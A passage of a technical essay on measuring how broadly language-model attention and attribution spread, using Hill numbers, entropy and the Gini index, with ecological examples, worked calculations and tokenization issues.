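Many indices that look different are calculated from the same sum, and Jost proves that all indices based on the same order convert to the same effective number. For example, Simpson's index, its inverse and the Gini–Simpson index all convert to the Hill number of order 2. Jost describes a community with a richness of 100, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.967. These figures are hard to compare directly, but they convert to 100, 50 and 30 species, and the steep fall shows that a few species dominate.

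### Six properties

The table writes D(p) for the breadth of a list of shares p.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The order of the list makes no difference. | D(p₁, p₂, …) = D(p₂, p₁, …) |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in the shares change breadth only slightly. | If p approaches r, D(p) approaches D(r) |
| Transfer | Moving part of a larger share to a smaller one increases breadth, as long as the smaller one stays smaller. | D(…, pᵢ − t, …, pⱼ + t, …) > D(p) if 0 < t < (pᵢ − pⱼ)/2 |
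| Indifference to absent categories | Adding a category with a share of zero changes nothing. | D(p₁, …, pₛ, 0) = D(p₁, …, pₛ) |
| Effective number | The breadth of n equal shares is n. | D(1/n, …, 1/n) = n |
| Replication | Pooling m equally large, equally diverse groups with no category in common multiplies breadth by m. | D(p/m, …, p/m) = m × D(p), with m copies of p/m |

Hill numbers of every positive, finite order have all six properties. Richness, the number of species present, lacks continuity. Tom Leinster notes in *Entropy and Diversity: The Axiomatic Approach* (2021) that it treats a share of 0.0001 quite differently from a share of 0. Counting the tokens above some threshold has the same weakness. If 50 tokens each have an attention weight of 0.0101 and the threshold is 0.01, a change in the fourth decimal place of each weight can take the count from 50 to zero.

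The transfer property comes from economics, where it is called the Pigou–Dalton principle. Jost (2018), in *¿Qué entendemos por diversidad?*, restates it for species: with a fixed number of species and individuals, diversity should rise when abundance moves from one species to a rarer one. Richness doesn't change under such transfers, and the Hill number of order infinity changes only if the transfer changes the largest share.

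It seems obvious that a measure of a meadow's diversity shouldn't change when the surveyor's checklist includes species that don't live there. It is less obvious that a measure of a language model's attention should leave out pages that received no attention, because those pages are still part of the file.

The effective-number property sets the scale for equal shares, and replication extends it to unequal ones. In his original version of replication, Hill divided every species into two equal groups, such as males and females, and counted each group as a separate species. Diversity should then double, however unequal the species were. The result therefore depends on the unit being counted. If a tokenizer split every word into two tokens with equal weights, the effective number of tokens would double even though the model read the same text.

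### Why raw entropy misleads

Shannon entropy has the first four properties but not the last two. When you pool m groups as the replication principle describes, the entropy rises by ln m instead of growing m-fold. Percentage changes in entropy are therefore misleading, as Leinster shows with an example adapted from Jost. If a plague wipes out 90% of a continent's million equally common species, the entropy falls by only 17%. If a community of four equally common species loses one, the entropy falls by 21%, which makes the smaller loss look worse. The effective number falls by 90% in the first case and by 25% in the second.

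The distortion gets worse as the number of species grows. If 30 million equally common species fall to 15 million, the entropy drops only from 17.2 to 16.5, or about 4%. The Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two randomly picked individuals belong to different species, is even less useful here because it can't exceed 1 and is already close to 1 in any diverse community. Jost points out that the extinction of 90% of the species may change it by less than 1%.

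Leinster also adapts an imaginary court case from Jost. An oil company plans work that would destroy all wildlife on 8 of 16 equally large islands. The islands share no species and each has an effective number of 4, so the group has 64 effective species before the work and 32 afterwards. The entropy after the work is ln 32, which is 83% of ln 64. The company's lawyers can therefore argue that 83% of the diversity will survive, while the environmentalists' lawyers can argue that the doomed islands contain 83% of it. Both calculations are correct, but the true loss by any reasonable standard is 50%.

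An AI company could make the same mistake when it compares two versions of a model. Suppose the old version draws on effectively 40 sentences of a contract and the new version on only 20. The entropy falls by 19%, from 3.69 to 3.00 nats, and a reviewer might well dismiss the change even though the effective number of sentences has halved. Jost's example is a community whose entropy is 4.5 before a treatment and 4.1 after it. Researchers would usually call the difference small, but the effective number of species has dropped from 90 to 60.

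However, entropy works for ranking texts. A higher entropy always means a higher Hill number of order 1, so an alarm set at 1.10 nats goes off in the same cases as one set at three effective tokens. You need to convert entropy to the Hill number when someone will interpret the size of a value or of a change in it.

### What Leinster's theorems prove and assume

Leinster proves two theorems about which formulas have properties like these. In both, a community is only a list of shares, so ten species of larch count for as much as ten very different trees. Leinster and Cobbold remove this limitation by accounting for the similarity between species.

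The more general theorem has six conditions. Four are modest: symmetry, no effect from absent categories, continuity when all shares are above zero, and a breadth of 1 for a single category. The fifth is replication. The sixth, which Leinster calls modular monotonicity, applies to a total made up of separate groups. For example, if a contract has three chapters whose shares of the attribution are fixed, and the breadth within each chapter rises or stays the same, the breadth of the whole contract must not fall. Leinster proves that a formula meets all six conditions if and only if it is a Hill number of some order.

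Modular monotonicity rules out even some reasonable-looking compromises, such as the average of the Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2. This average meets the other five conditions, but it isn't itself a Hill number, so the theorem implies that it fails modular monotonicity. There must be some contract for which the average falls even though the breadth within each chapter has risen or stayed the same.

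The theorem allows negative orders, which make poor measures of breadth. At order minus infinity, the Hill number is one divided by the smallest share, so two tokens with shares of 0.99 and 0.01 would have a breadth of 100. Leinster shows that also requiring two categories to have a breadth of at most 2 excludes all negative orders. The theorem doesn't assume the transfer property, but every Hill number of a positive, finite order has it.

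The other theorem, which builds on Routledge's 1979 work, fixes a positive order q. It assumes that the index is continuous, symmetric and an effective number. It also assumes that the total breadth of a set of non-overlapping groups equals the breadth of the split between the groups times an average of the breadths within them. Only the Hill number of order q meets these conditions. The order determines the kind of average, which at order 1 is a geometric mean weighted by each group's share. Leinster's example has two equally common genera, one with 45 equally common species and the other with 5. The breadth of the split is 2 and the geometric mean of 45 and 5 is 15, so these 50 species are as diverse as 30 equally common ones.

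Neither theorem determines which order to use. The first allows any order, and the second has you choose the kind of average in advance, which fixes the order. The theorems also don't show that replication is the right requirement for a neural network. If you accept replication and the other conditions, you have to use a Hill number, but someone who wants breadth to be a fraction of the input would reject replication.

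### The six criteria for sparsity

Researchers in signal processing usually measure sparsity, the opposite of breadth. A signal is sparse if a few of its numbers hold most of the total. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, proposed six criteria for such a measure. Four come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality of wealth, which explains some of their names. The last column of the table shows how a Hill number of any positive, finite order responds to the change each criterion describes.

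| Criterion | Change to the list | Required effect on sparsity | Effect on the Hill number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move part of a larger entry to a smaller one | Falls | Rises |
| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same number | None | None |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every entry | Falls | Rises |
| Bill Gates | Keep increasing an entry that is already large enough | Rises | Falls |
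| Cloning | Add an exact copy of the whole list | None | Doubles |
| Babies | Add an entry of zero | Rises | None |

Rising Tide applies only if the entries are not all equal. Sparsity is the opposite of breadth, and when the criteria are reversed to describe breadth, Hill numbers meet the first four but not Cloning or Babies. The list 0, 1, 3, 5, which Hurley and Rickard use in many of their counterexamples, has a Gini index of 0.47 and an order-1 Hill number of 2.6. Adding a copy of the list leaves the Gini index at 0.47 but doubles the Hill number to 5.1. Adding a single zero to the original list raises the Gini index to 0.58 and doesn't change the Hill number.

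Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures, and only the Gini index met all six criteria. They argue for Cloning, one of the six, on the grounds that a measure should approach a stable value as you draw more numbers from the same source. They tested this with lists of increasing length drawn from a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random counts, and only three measures converged, including the Gini index. The Hoyer measure came second overall. It fails only Cloning, and they admit that this criterion is "arguable" for some applications.

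Only Cloning causes the conflict with Hill numbers, because Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also satisfy Babies. The list 3, 1 illustrates their argument. By Cloning, three copies of the list are as sparse as one. Dividing the third copy equally between the other two gives 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0. This raises the sparsity, because it takes from entries and gives to others that are at least as large, the reverse of Robin Hood. Multiplying everything by two-thirds gives 3, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, which by Scaling is equally sparse. That is two copies of 3, 1, 0, so by Cloning it is exactly as sparse as 3, 1, 0. Adding a zero to 3, 1 has therefore made it sparser.

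Their results could also mislead readers about Shannon entropy. The ordinary entropy of the shares, with its sign reversed so that it rises with sparsity, meets the same four criteria as the Hill numbers. The two measures with Shannon's name in the comparison fail all six criteria, but neither is the entropy of the shares. One squares every entry before computing the shares, which turns shares of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.99 and 0.01. The other doesn't convert the entries to shares at all.

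Hurley and Rickard's results for the squared version don't seem to match their formula. They list the measure as failing Scaling, but the formula divides by the sum of the squares, so multiplying every entry by the same number can't change the result. The printed sign also makes the measure rise as the entries become more equal, although they say they adjusted all the measures to rise with sparsity.

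### A count or a fraction

Suppose ten tokens share all the attribution equally, once in a context of 1,000 tokens and once in a context of a million. Normalized entropy is the Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens.

| Index | 10 of 1,000 tokens | 10 of 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hill number (any order from 0 up) | 10 | 10 |
| Gini index | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
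| Normalized entropy | 0.33 | 0.17 |

When k of N tokens have equal shares of the attention and the others have none, the Gini index is 1 − k/N, the fraction of tokens that receive no attention, and the Hill number is k, the number of tokens that receive some.

A count is the right choice for an overseer who wants to check the passages behind an answer, because the number of passages to check doesn't depend on how much unused text surrounds them. It is also the right choice for finding out whether a medical recommendation rests on more than one study. A fraction is better when the task covers the whole input. A model that draws on ten sentences to summarize a contract has done well if the contract has twelve sentences and badly if it has 300. The manager who has to sign off on the plant restart also needs a fraction, because the worry is that the model skipped most of the incident file.

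Either kind of index can mislead when the file changes. Adding a thousand irrelevant pages pushes the Gini index towards 1, even if the model still uses the same ten tokens. Pasting in a second copy of the file adds no new content, but it can double the Hill number if the model divides its attention equally between the copies. An index with the Cloning property gives a more sensible answer in that case, unless you count identical passages as one category.

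You can also divide a Hill number by N, the number of categories in the input, to get a fraction. Appending an exact copy of the list doubles both the Hill number and N, so the ratio stays the same, and adding a zero makes the ratio smaller. One minus this ratio therefore meets all six of Hurley and Rickard's criteria for every positive, finite order. They didn't include it among the fifteen measures they compared, so their comparison doesn't show that someone who accepts the criteria must choose the Gini index. Readers can get both the count and the fraction from "effectively 10 of 1,000 tokens", but they can get neither from a Gini index of 0.99 unless they know that the shares are equal.

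The Gini index of a whole context also combines how many tokens receive attention with how evenly those tokens share it, and you may want to keep the two apart. In the example, the ten tokens that receive attention have equal shares, and the index is high only because the other tokens have none. *Loet Leydesdorff, interdisciplinarity, and diversity*, an article about measuring how many fields a piece of research draws on, describes a related finding by Chao and Ricotta that evenness calculated from the Gini index is a "dual" concept, meaning that it responds to more than one component of diversity.

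A normalized entropy of h corresponds to an effective number of N to the power of h, so it is neither a count nor a fraction. A value of 0.5 means about 32 effective tokens in a context of 1,000, but 1,000 effective tokens in a context of a million. In the example, the fraction of tokens that the model used fell a thousandfold, but the normalized entropy only halved. Normalized entropy also fails Cloning, since 20 equal shares among 2,000 tokens give 0.39 instead of 0.33. It's a poor choice for texts of different lengths, but it does little harm if N never changes, as in the study of image models with 64 patches, where it ranks the heads in the same order as raw entropy.

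### Is there a "true" diversity?

Jost's 2006 article called effective numbers "true diversities", but Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008), in *Is there a "true" diversity?*, argue that the measure is not what the name suggests. Hurlbert's older complaint, that "diversity" has no agreed meaning, was more radical, because it implies that a formula can hardly capture the word's true meaning.

The critics have a reasonable objection to the name "true diversity". Hill numbers are a family of measures, and which of the two hypothetical forests from the introduction is more diverse depends on the order you use. You would have to choose an order before calling any one number the true diversity, and Leinster writes of the different orders that "no single viewpoint is right or wrong".

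Jost replied to Hurlbert that diversity is a meaningful concept, but that biologists had confused it with the indices used to measure it. The radius of a sphere is an index of its volume, because a larger radius always means a larger volume, but an engineer who used the radius in place of the volume in an equation would get dangerously wrong results. Jost accepts that raw indices are useful for specific purposes, and the 2018 article claims only that effective numbers capture most of what biologists mean by diversity.

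I would drop the word "true", because the practical case for Hill numbers doesn't need it. If people will read a breadth figure as a count, or report that it has halved, the index must satisfy replication. If they want to know how hard it is to guess which token a randomly drawn unit of attention went to, entropy is the right measure.

### Tests with known answers

The code for a breadth measure is a few lines long, but it's easy to get wrong, and wrong answers often look plausible. The properties above determine the right answer for simple lists, so you can test the code before you run it on a model. The tests in this table are for the Hill number of order 1.

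| Input | Right answer | Typical wrong answer and its cause |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on one of 100 tokens | 1 | 99, from applying the softmax a second time |
| Two equal shares | 2 | 2.72 or 1.62, from mixing natural and base-two logarithms |
| Ten equal shares and 990 zeros | 10 | "Not a number", from multiplying zero by the logarithm of zero |
| Ten entries of 0.029 each | An error message, since they don't add up to one | 2.8, from dropping an attention sink without rescaling the other weights |
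| Any list with each share split into two halves | Twice the answer for the original list | The original answer plus 0.69, from reporting raw entropy |

Programmers commonly add a tiny number to every share to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but this can distort the result. Suppose that one token in a context of a million has all the weight, and the code adds a millionth to every share and then rescales them. The additions total 1, as much as the original weight, so the token is left with about half the weight and the effective number is about 2,000 instead of 1. It's safer to leave the zeros out of the sum.

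The double softmax in the first row is described in *Should We Attend More or Less?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether language models become less biased when they spread their attention more widely. To calculate attention entropy, Zayed and colleagues average the attention weights over all the heads in a layer, apply a softmax to the averages and compute the Shannon entropy of the result. They write that this follows a 2022 procedure by Attanasio and colleagues.

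The averages already add up to one, so they don't need another softmax, and applying one flattens them almost completely. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each weight. Since the weights lie between 0 and 1, the results lie between 1 and 2.72, so no token can end up with more than 2.72 times the share of another. If one of 100 tokens has all the attention, the second softmax gives it a share of 0.027 and each of the others 0.0098. The entropy is then 4.595 nats, or about 99 effective tokens, compared with 4.605 nats, or 100 effective tokens, for perfectly even attention. Someone who didn't know the formula would conclude from these figures that the model attends very broadly in both cases.

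The paper's main result doesn't depend on this calculation. Zayed and colleagues changed the spread of attention by multiplying the attention scores by a factor before the model's own softmax. They chose the factor that made predictions depend least on the gender words in a text, while limiting the loss of accuracy. On a set of tweets labeled as sexist or not, the best factor for the language model BERT was 0.5, which spreads attention out. For RoBERTa, a similar model, it was 4, which concentrates attention. They concluded that whether broader attention makes a model fairer depends on the model and the data.

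The second softmax would matter more for Attanasio and colleagues, who trained models to maximize attention entropy. If their code follows the same description, the number they maximized is almost the same whether a model attends to a single word or to the whole sentence.

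## Deciding how much rare categories should count

The order q chosen for a Hill number can determine which of two cases looks broader. In an invented example, one attention head gives 0.90 of its attention to a single token and 0.001 to each of a hundred others, while a second head divides its attention equally among three tokens. The first head looks broader at order 0, with 101 tokens against 3, but narrower at order 1, with 2.19 against 3.

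### What the order does

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, treat the order as a choice of average. They work out how common the average individual's species is and take the reciprocal. The calculation is easier to follow using rarity, which is one divided by a category's share. In the first head, the main token has a rarity of 1/0.90, or 1.11, and each of the others has a rarity of 1/0.001, or 1,000. A Hill number is an average of these rarities weighted by share, and the order determines only the type of average. At every order, the main token therefore has nine-tenths of the weight, and the hundred small tokens together have one-tenth.

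At order 0, the measure is the ordinary mean of the rarities, 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101. The small tokens dominate it because their rarities are so large, even though they have only one-tenth of the weight. At order 1, it is the geometric mean, 1.11^0.9 × 1,000^0.1 = 2.19, which large values affect much less. At order 2, it is the harmonic mean, 1/(0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.001) = 1.23, and the small tokens hardly matter. At order infinity, it is the smallest rarity, 1.11.

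| Order q | Average of the rarities | First head | Three equal tokens | Familiar index behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary mean | 101 | 3 | Richness |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 2.19 | 3 | Shannon entropy |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 1.23 | 3 | Simpson's index |
| Infinity | Smallest value | 1.11 | 3 | Berger–Parker index (the largest share) |

Other fields use the same numbers under different names. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) shows that several formulas statisticians use to judge a weighted sample are Hill numbers. Physicists call order 2 the "participation ratio", and *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) uses it to estimate how many tokens a position attends to. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) uses order 1 on an image model that summarizes each picture in 49 learned "representatives". In the last block, image tokens wrote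 to an effective 20 of the 49 and read from an effective 37.

Jost considers order 1 special because it weights each species by its frequency and favors neither rare species nor common ones. Even so, a long tail of tiny shares can have a large effect at order 1. In the first head, the hundred small tokens hold 10% of the attention but contribute 0.69 of the 0.79 nats of entropy, or 88%.

### Comparing whole profiles

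You can avoid committing to one order by plotting a diversity profile, a graph of the effective number against the order q. For the first head, the profile drops from 101 at order 0 to 16.9 at order 0.5 and 2.19 at order 1, then flattens out. For the head that attends equally to three tokens, it is a horizontal line at 3. The two profiles cross near order 0.88, so the first head is broader only below that order.

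If one profile lies entirely above another, its case is broader at every order. If the profiles cross, which case is broader depends on the order, and the location of the crossing shows how the two differ. Leinster and Cobbold describe a coral reef surveyed in 1996 and 2005. The 2005 count was three species lower, but the effective number of species was two to three higher at orders of 1 and above. The profiles cross at about q = 0.3. The reef had lost rare species, and the remaining ones had become more equally common.

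A crossing at a high order means that the ranking changes only when the most common species count for nearly everything. In one subfamily of butterflies in the Ecuadorian rainforest, the profiles for the canopy and the understorey cross at about q = 3.1. The understorey is more diverse at all lower orders, and the canopy is slightly more diverse at higher ones.

Profiles often cross. Leinster and Cobbold cite data on animals living in the seabed at 16 Norwegian sites, where the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs. The order of the two sites in each of those pairs depends on the choice of index.

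The values at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity usually give a good idea of the whole profile, because most profiles fall steeply between 0 and 1 and level off soon after 2. But these values can fail to show that two profiles cross twice. This double crossing occurs for one pair of profiles in data on what flounders eat at three places in an Irish estuary, although the differences between the two are very small.

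### Why richness fails for softmax attention

The left end of the profile is useless for ordinary attention. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so order 0 only gives the length of the context. Computers round extremely small weights to zero (below about 0.00000003 in one common 16-bit format), but the count of remaining weights then depends on the number format as well as the model.

Higher orders reduce the influence of context length without removing it. If a head's highest score never exceeds its lowest by more than 10, no weight can be more than *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large as another. In a context of a million tokens, the largest weight is then at most 0.022, so the effective number is at least 45 even at order infinity. Vasylenko, Treviso and Martins (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that the normalized entropy of softmax attention approaches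 1 as the text grows, if the scores stay within fixed bounds. *Relevant and Irrelevant* tested contexts of 16 to 128 tokens and found that the participation ratio grew roughly in proportion to length in both settings. The paper dismisses this growth as an artifact of the softmax.

Some models use a different function that can produce zeros. Vasylenko and colleagues study a family of these functions called α-entmax. With α = 2, the head subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, setting the threshold so that the weights add up to one. For scores of 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, the threshold is 1.47 and the weights are 0.53, 0.33, 0.13, 0 and 0. The softmax would give 0.29, 0.23, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.13. Richness is now 3 instead of 5, and the count is meaningful because the head takes nothing from the last two tokens. Adding irrelevant text needn't change the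 count either, because a new token with a low enough score gets no weight, whereas under the softmax it would always take some from the other tokens.

Even then, richness should be interpreted carefully. Doubling all five scores leaves only two tokens with any weight, so richness partly depends on how large the model's scores are. Richness also counts a weight of 0.0001 the same as a weight of 0.5. If a model always selects a fixed number of tokens, say 2,000, richness always equals that number.

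### Counting scores above a threshold

A common way around the problem is to count only the scores above some threshold. Saifullah and colleagues still include such a measure, the fraction of features with "non-negligible" attribution, alongside entropy and the Gini index. In the first invented head, a threshold of 0.0005 gives 101 tokens and a threshold of 0.002 gives 1. The head with three equal tokens gives 3 in both cases, so the choice of threshold determines which head looks broader. The choice of the order q can also change which head looks broader, but its effect is gradual, and no tiny change in q could turn 101 into 1.

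With a fixed threshold, a very broad attribution can also look like a very narrow one. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) measure the share of words whose attribution score is at least 0.1 in absolute value. They prefer low values, except for zero, which only means that every score fell below the threshold. This can happen when many words share the attribution.

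Dhaini and colleagues tested whether explanations are equally good for sentences about men and women. They applied six attribution methods to five language models, using pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words. The Gini index and the threshold count are both supposed to capture how concentrated an explanation is. On the two datasets where the task was to identify the gender, the Gini index differed significantly between the sexes in 70% of runs, and the threshold count in only 49.5%. On a dataset of stereotypes, the figures were 68% and 40%. The threshold count probably misses more differences because it only changes when a score crosses 0.1, though the researchers didn't test this.

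Keeping a fixed number of the largest weights is another way to cut off the tail. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which uses attention entropy to study how models learn to reason, checks its main results with a version of the entropy that keeps only the top k weights, rescaled to add up to one. For the first invented head, the order-1 effective number is 1.08 with the top 10 tokens, 1.50 with the top 50 and 2.19 with all of them. This truncation is harmless as a robustness check, but a report that gave only the 1.08 figure would need to state k.

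### How ecologists treat false rare species

The argument for ignoring rare categories is that many of them may not be real. When ecologists identify species from DNA, the sequencing machine sometimes misreads a letter, and the faulty sequence can look like a "singleton", a species that turned up exactly once. Ecologists can't discard all singletons, because real species that are rare also tend to turn up once.

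According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, the program DADA2 removes singletons and DEBLUR keeps them, so a sample's estimated richness depends on which program researchers use. Under the guidelines, authors should report which one they used. Removing singletons can change the estimate by more than the number removed, because some methods also use the number of singletons to estimate how many species the sample missed.

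Sequencing errors mostly inflate the number of species seen only once, called singletons. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, correct this count without deciding which singletons are false. They treat the numbers of species seen two, three and four times as reliable and use them to estimate the true number of singletons. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* applies the method to insects by deleting the estimated surplus of singletons at random from each sample. It also adjusts the method, which could give negative numbers when data were sparse.

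Filtering out rare categories can also remove real ones. *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates*, a study of zooplankton, reports that keeping singletons mostly split known species into extra units, but in a few cases revealed a species that the analysis had otherwise missed. If errors were producing the extra units, the number of units should have risen with the number of sequences read. It didn't, so some of the extra units were probably real genetic variants.

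Attribution scores aren't counts, so Chiu and Chao's correction doesn't carry over directly, but the same idea could work with a different reference. For instance, you could add passages known to be irrelevant to the question and measure their scores. Similar scores for other parts of the text would then be only weak evidence that the model used those parts.

### Noise in attribution scores

Small false attributions affect the orders very differently. Suppose that a model really draws on three tokens equally, but the attribution method spreads 10% of the total evenly over many irrelevant ones. These figures are invented:

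| Order q | No noise | Noise over 1,000 tokens | Noise over 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,003 | 1,000,003 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Infinity | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Most researchers use order 1, in the form of entropy. At that order, a modest amount of noise more than doubles the measured breadth, and the error grows with the length of the text. At order 2, the error stays at 23% as the text gets longer.

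High orders do not protect against the opposite kind of noise, a few false scores that are very large. If one irrelevant token receives 80% of the attribution and the three real ones split the rest equally, the effective number falls from 3 to 2.1 at order 1, 1.5 at order 2 and 1.25 at order infinity.

Both kinds appear in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, which compares six attribution methods on six image networks. Irregular gradients can give small scores to pixels all over the picture, which raises the entropy. But one method, IDGI, puts much of its attribution on a few isolated pixels with extreme values. It had the second-lowest entropy on every network and the highest Gini index on five of the six, so it is highly concentrated by both measures. Yet it was the worst of the six methods at locating the object. Its overlap with the object's true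 outline was between 0.7% and 3%, compared with 11% to 16% for the paper's own method.

The paper also estimates the noise in each map directly, from how erratically neighboring pixels vary. The rank correlation between this estimate and any measure of concentration was at most 0.66, and it fell to 0.43 or less when the paper's own method was excluded. This is decent evidence that concentration is a poor test for noise, but the noise estimate depends on the overall size of the scores. Dividing every score in a map by ten would cut the estimated noise a hundredfold without changing any of the shares, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in scale.

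Low concentration can also be correct. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested explanations of satellite images. One image showed almost nothing but forest. An attribution map that highlighted all of the forest had a Gini index of 0.08, while a map that highlighted one small area scored 0.47. Researchers who use the index as a quality score would prefer the second map, which Klotz and colleagues call misleading. Random attributions on the same set of images averaged 0.19, which is more concentrated than the accurate forest map.

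Klotz and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves. A good metric should barely change after a slight disturbance to the image or the network, but change clearly when the disturbance alters the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, entropy scored 0.63 and the Gini index 0.57, compared with 0.79 for the best of the ten metrics. Entropy and the Gini index lost points mainly because they changed too little after disturbances that altered the prediction.

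When a breadth measure gives a high effective number, the evidence may be spread out, the attribution may be noisy, or both. The shares alone are not enough to tell which.

### Choosing an order for oversight

Someone who has to sign off on an AI system's recommendation has a good reason to want a low order. Suppose that the system from the introduction reviews 40-section incident files, and that its breadth comes from the measured effect of removing each section, which can be zero. In one month, three sections typically have 30% each and the other 37 share the last 10% equally. After an update, 20 of those 37 have no effect at all, and the other 17 share the 10%. (These figures are invented too.)

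| Order q | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.70 |

The system has stopped using half of the file. Richness shows this clearly, but order 1 falls by only 7% and order 2 is unchanged to two decimal places, so an overseer who relied on order 2 because it is stable would get no warning.

However, real removal effects are rarely exactly zero. Rerunning the measurement might give those 20 sections effects of 0.0001, which would bring richness back to 40. People would soon stop trusting an alarm that goes off whenever a tiny score appears or disappears. Order 2 would give almost the same value each time, and it would still change if one of the three main sections dropped out.

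Performance on a task doesn't settle which order to use either. Aizawa and Igaue (2026), in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning*, speed up image models by discarding image patches whose attention is widely spread. They measure the spread with Rényi entropy, which is the logarithm of the Hill number of the same order, and they tried orders 1, 2, 5 and 10. On photographs of aircraft, the larger of their two models did best with order 1 when it kept 60% of the patches at each pruning step, with 82.2% accuracy against 75.5% for order 5. When it kept 50%, it did worst with order 1, with 66.9% against 83.3%. Nothing about aircraft explains this reversal, so much of it is probably chance. Aizawa and Igaue report gains over an earlier method after picking the best order for each setting, which makes some gain likely even if the order doesn't matter.

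It makes sense to choose the orders before looking at the results and to report at least two. Orders 1 and 2 are a reasonable pair for attention weights and noisy attributions, and a large gap between their Hill numbers indicates a long tail worth examining. Order 0 is worth adding only when zeros are real. If the main worry is that the model neglected a particular section, such as the one on safety valves, it is better to look up that section's share than to lower q, because no Hill number shows which section was neglected.

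### When a tiny share decides the answer

Suppose one of the hundred tokens with a share of 0.001 is the word "not" in "the valve is not safe", and removing it reverses the recommendation. No choice of q shows how important the word is. At order 0 it is one of 101 tokens that all count the same, and at higher orders it counts for less. If the token with a share of 0.90 decided the answer instead, the effective number would be the same at every order, because the shares would be the same.

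Plotting the whole profile doesn't help. Leinster and Cobbold prove that two lists have the same profile only if they contain the same numbers, perhaps in a different order. The profile therefore preserves everything in the list except which token has which share, and the list doesn't show what would happen if a token were missing. *Relevant and Irrelevant* makes the same objection to attention entropy, whose value doesn't depend on whether the attended tokens carry useful information or random noise.

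A low order can show that small shares exist, but not which one matters. The only remedy is to compute the shares from a different quantity. If they come from the measured effect of removing each word, "not" has a large share and counts at every order.

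## Defining the categories and allowing for similar ones

If we remove one word at a time, we assume that the word is the right unit. If we removed single tokens or whole sentences instead, we would get a different list of shares, and so a different effective number, from the same model and text.

Ecologists have this problem with species, because it is often unclear where one species ends and the next begins. Leinster and Cobbold describe a hypothetical community in which three species have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. New genetic evidence then leads biologists to split the largest into two species with shares of 0.3 each. The organisms are the same as before, but the effective number of species rises from 2.45 to 3.72 at order 1 and doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 at order infinity.

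The boundaries in a text come from several sources. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, comes with the model. The evaluator picks a sentence splitter, which may mistake the period in "approx. 3 mm" for the end of a sentence. Whoever assembles the file decides whether a report and its appendix are one document or two.

### Mapping tokens to words

Tokenizers often split less common words. *More Than Words* (2021) mentions "ailments", which one tokenizer splits into "ai", "lm" and "ents". *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) mentions "spending", split into "sp" and "ending". Another tokenizer may keep both words whole, so you can't compare two models token by token if their tokenizers differ.

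The solution is to count units of the text, such as words, instead of each model's tokens. Most tokenizer software can report which characters of the original text each token covers. You split the text into words once for both models, then add up the shares of the tokens inside each word. If a token crosses a word boundary, you can divide its share in proportion to the characters on each side. With attention weights, the tokens being processed also differ between the models, so you also average the rows of all the tokens in the current word. Each averaged row still sums to one. The same procedure works for sentences.

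*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) instead finds word boundaries from markers that the tokenizer attaches to its tokens, or from spaces in the original text when there are no markers. It also needed extra rules to separate wrongly merged words such as "tuesdayquoting". Using character positions should avoid most of these errors, unless the original text is missing the space.

Suppose that two models read "old ailments return" and use it in exactly the same way. Model A's tokenizer keeps all three words whole, and their shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Model B's tokenizer splits "ailments" into three tokens, so it has five tokens with 0.2 each. These are the effective numbers at order 1 (the shares are invented):

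| Unit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Words, adding up the tokens | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Words, averaging the tokens | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Counted in tokens, model B looks almost twice as broad. Adding up the tokens removes the difference, but averaging them doesn't.

### Adding or averaging

Researchers disagree about how to combine the scores of a word's tokens, and *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) treats this as an open problem. *Explaining News Bias Detection* adds the tokens' SHAP values. These attribution scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and adding them within each word preserves that property. *More Than Words* averages the token scores to highlight important words for people in a survey.

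A breadth measure should add the shares of a word's tokens. Averaging them cuts the share of "ailments" from 0.6 to 0.2 before rescaling, only because the tokenizer split the word into three tokens.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah and colleagues group text features by word and image features by square patch before they compute most of their evaluation metrics, including entropy. They add up the scores in each group, then multiply the sum by the size of the smallest group divided by that group's size. A one-token word and a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colors both consist of 768 numbers, so their sums stay the same. For a word of *n* tokens, they divide the sum by *n*, which averages the scores over its tokens. The scaling is meant to stop large groups from looking important just because they contain more numbers.

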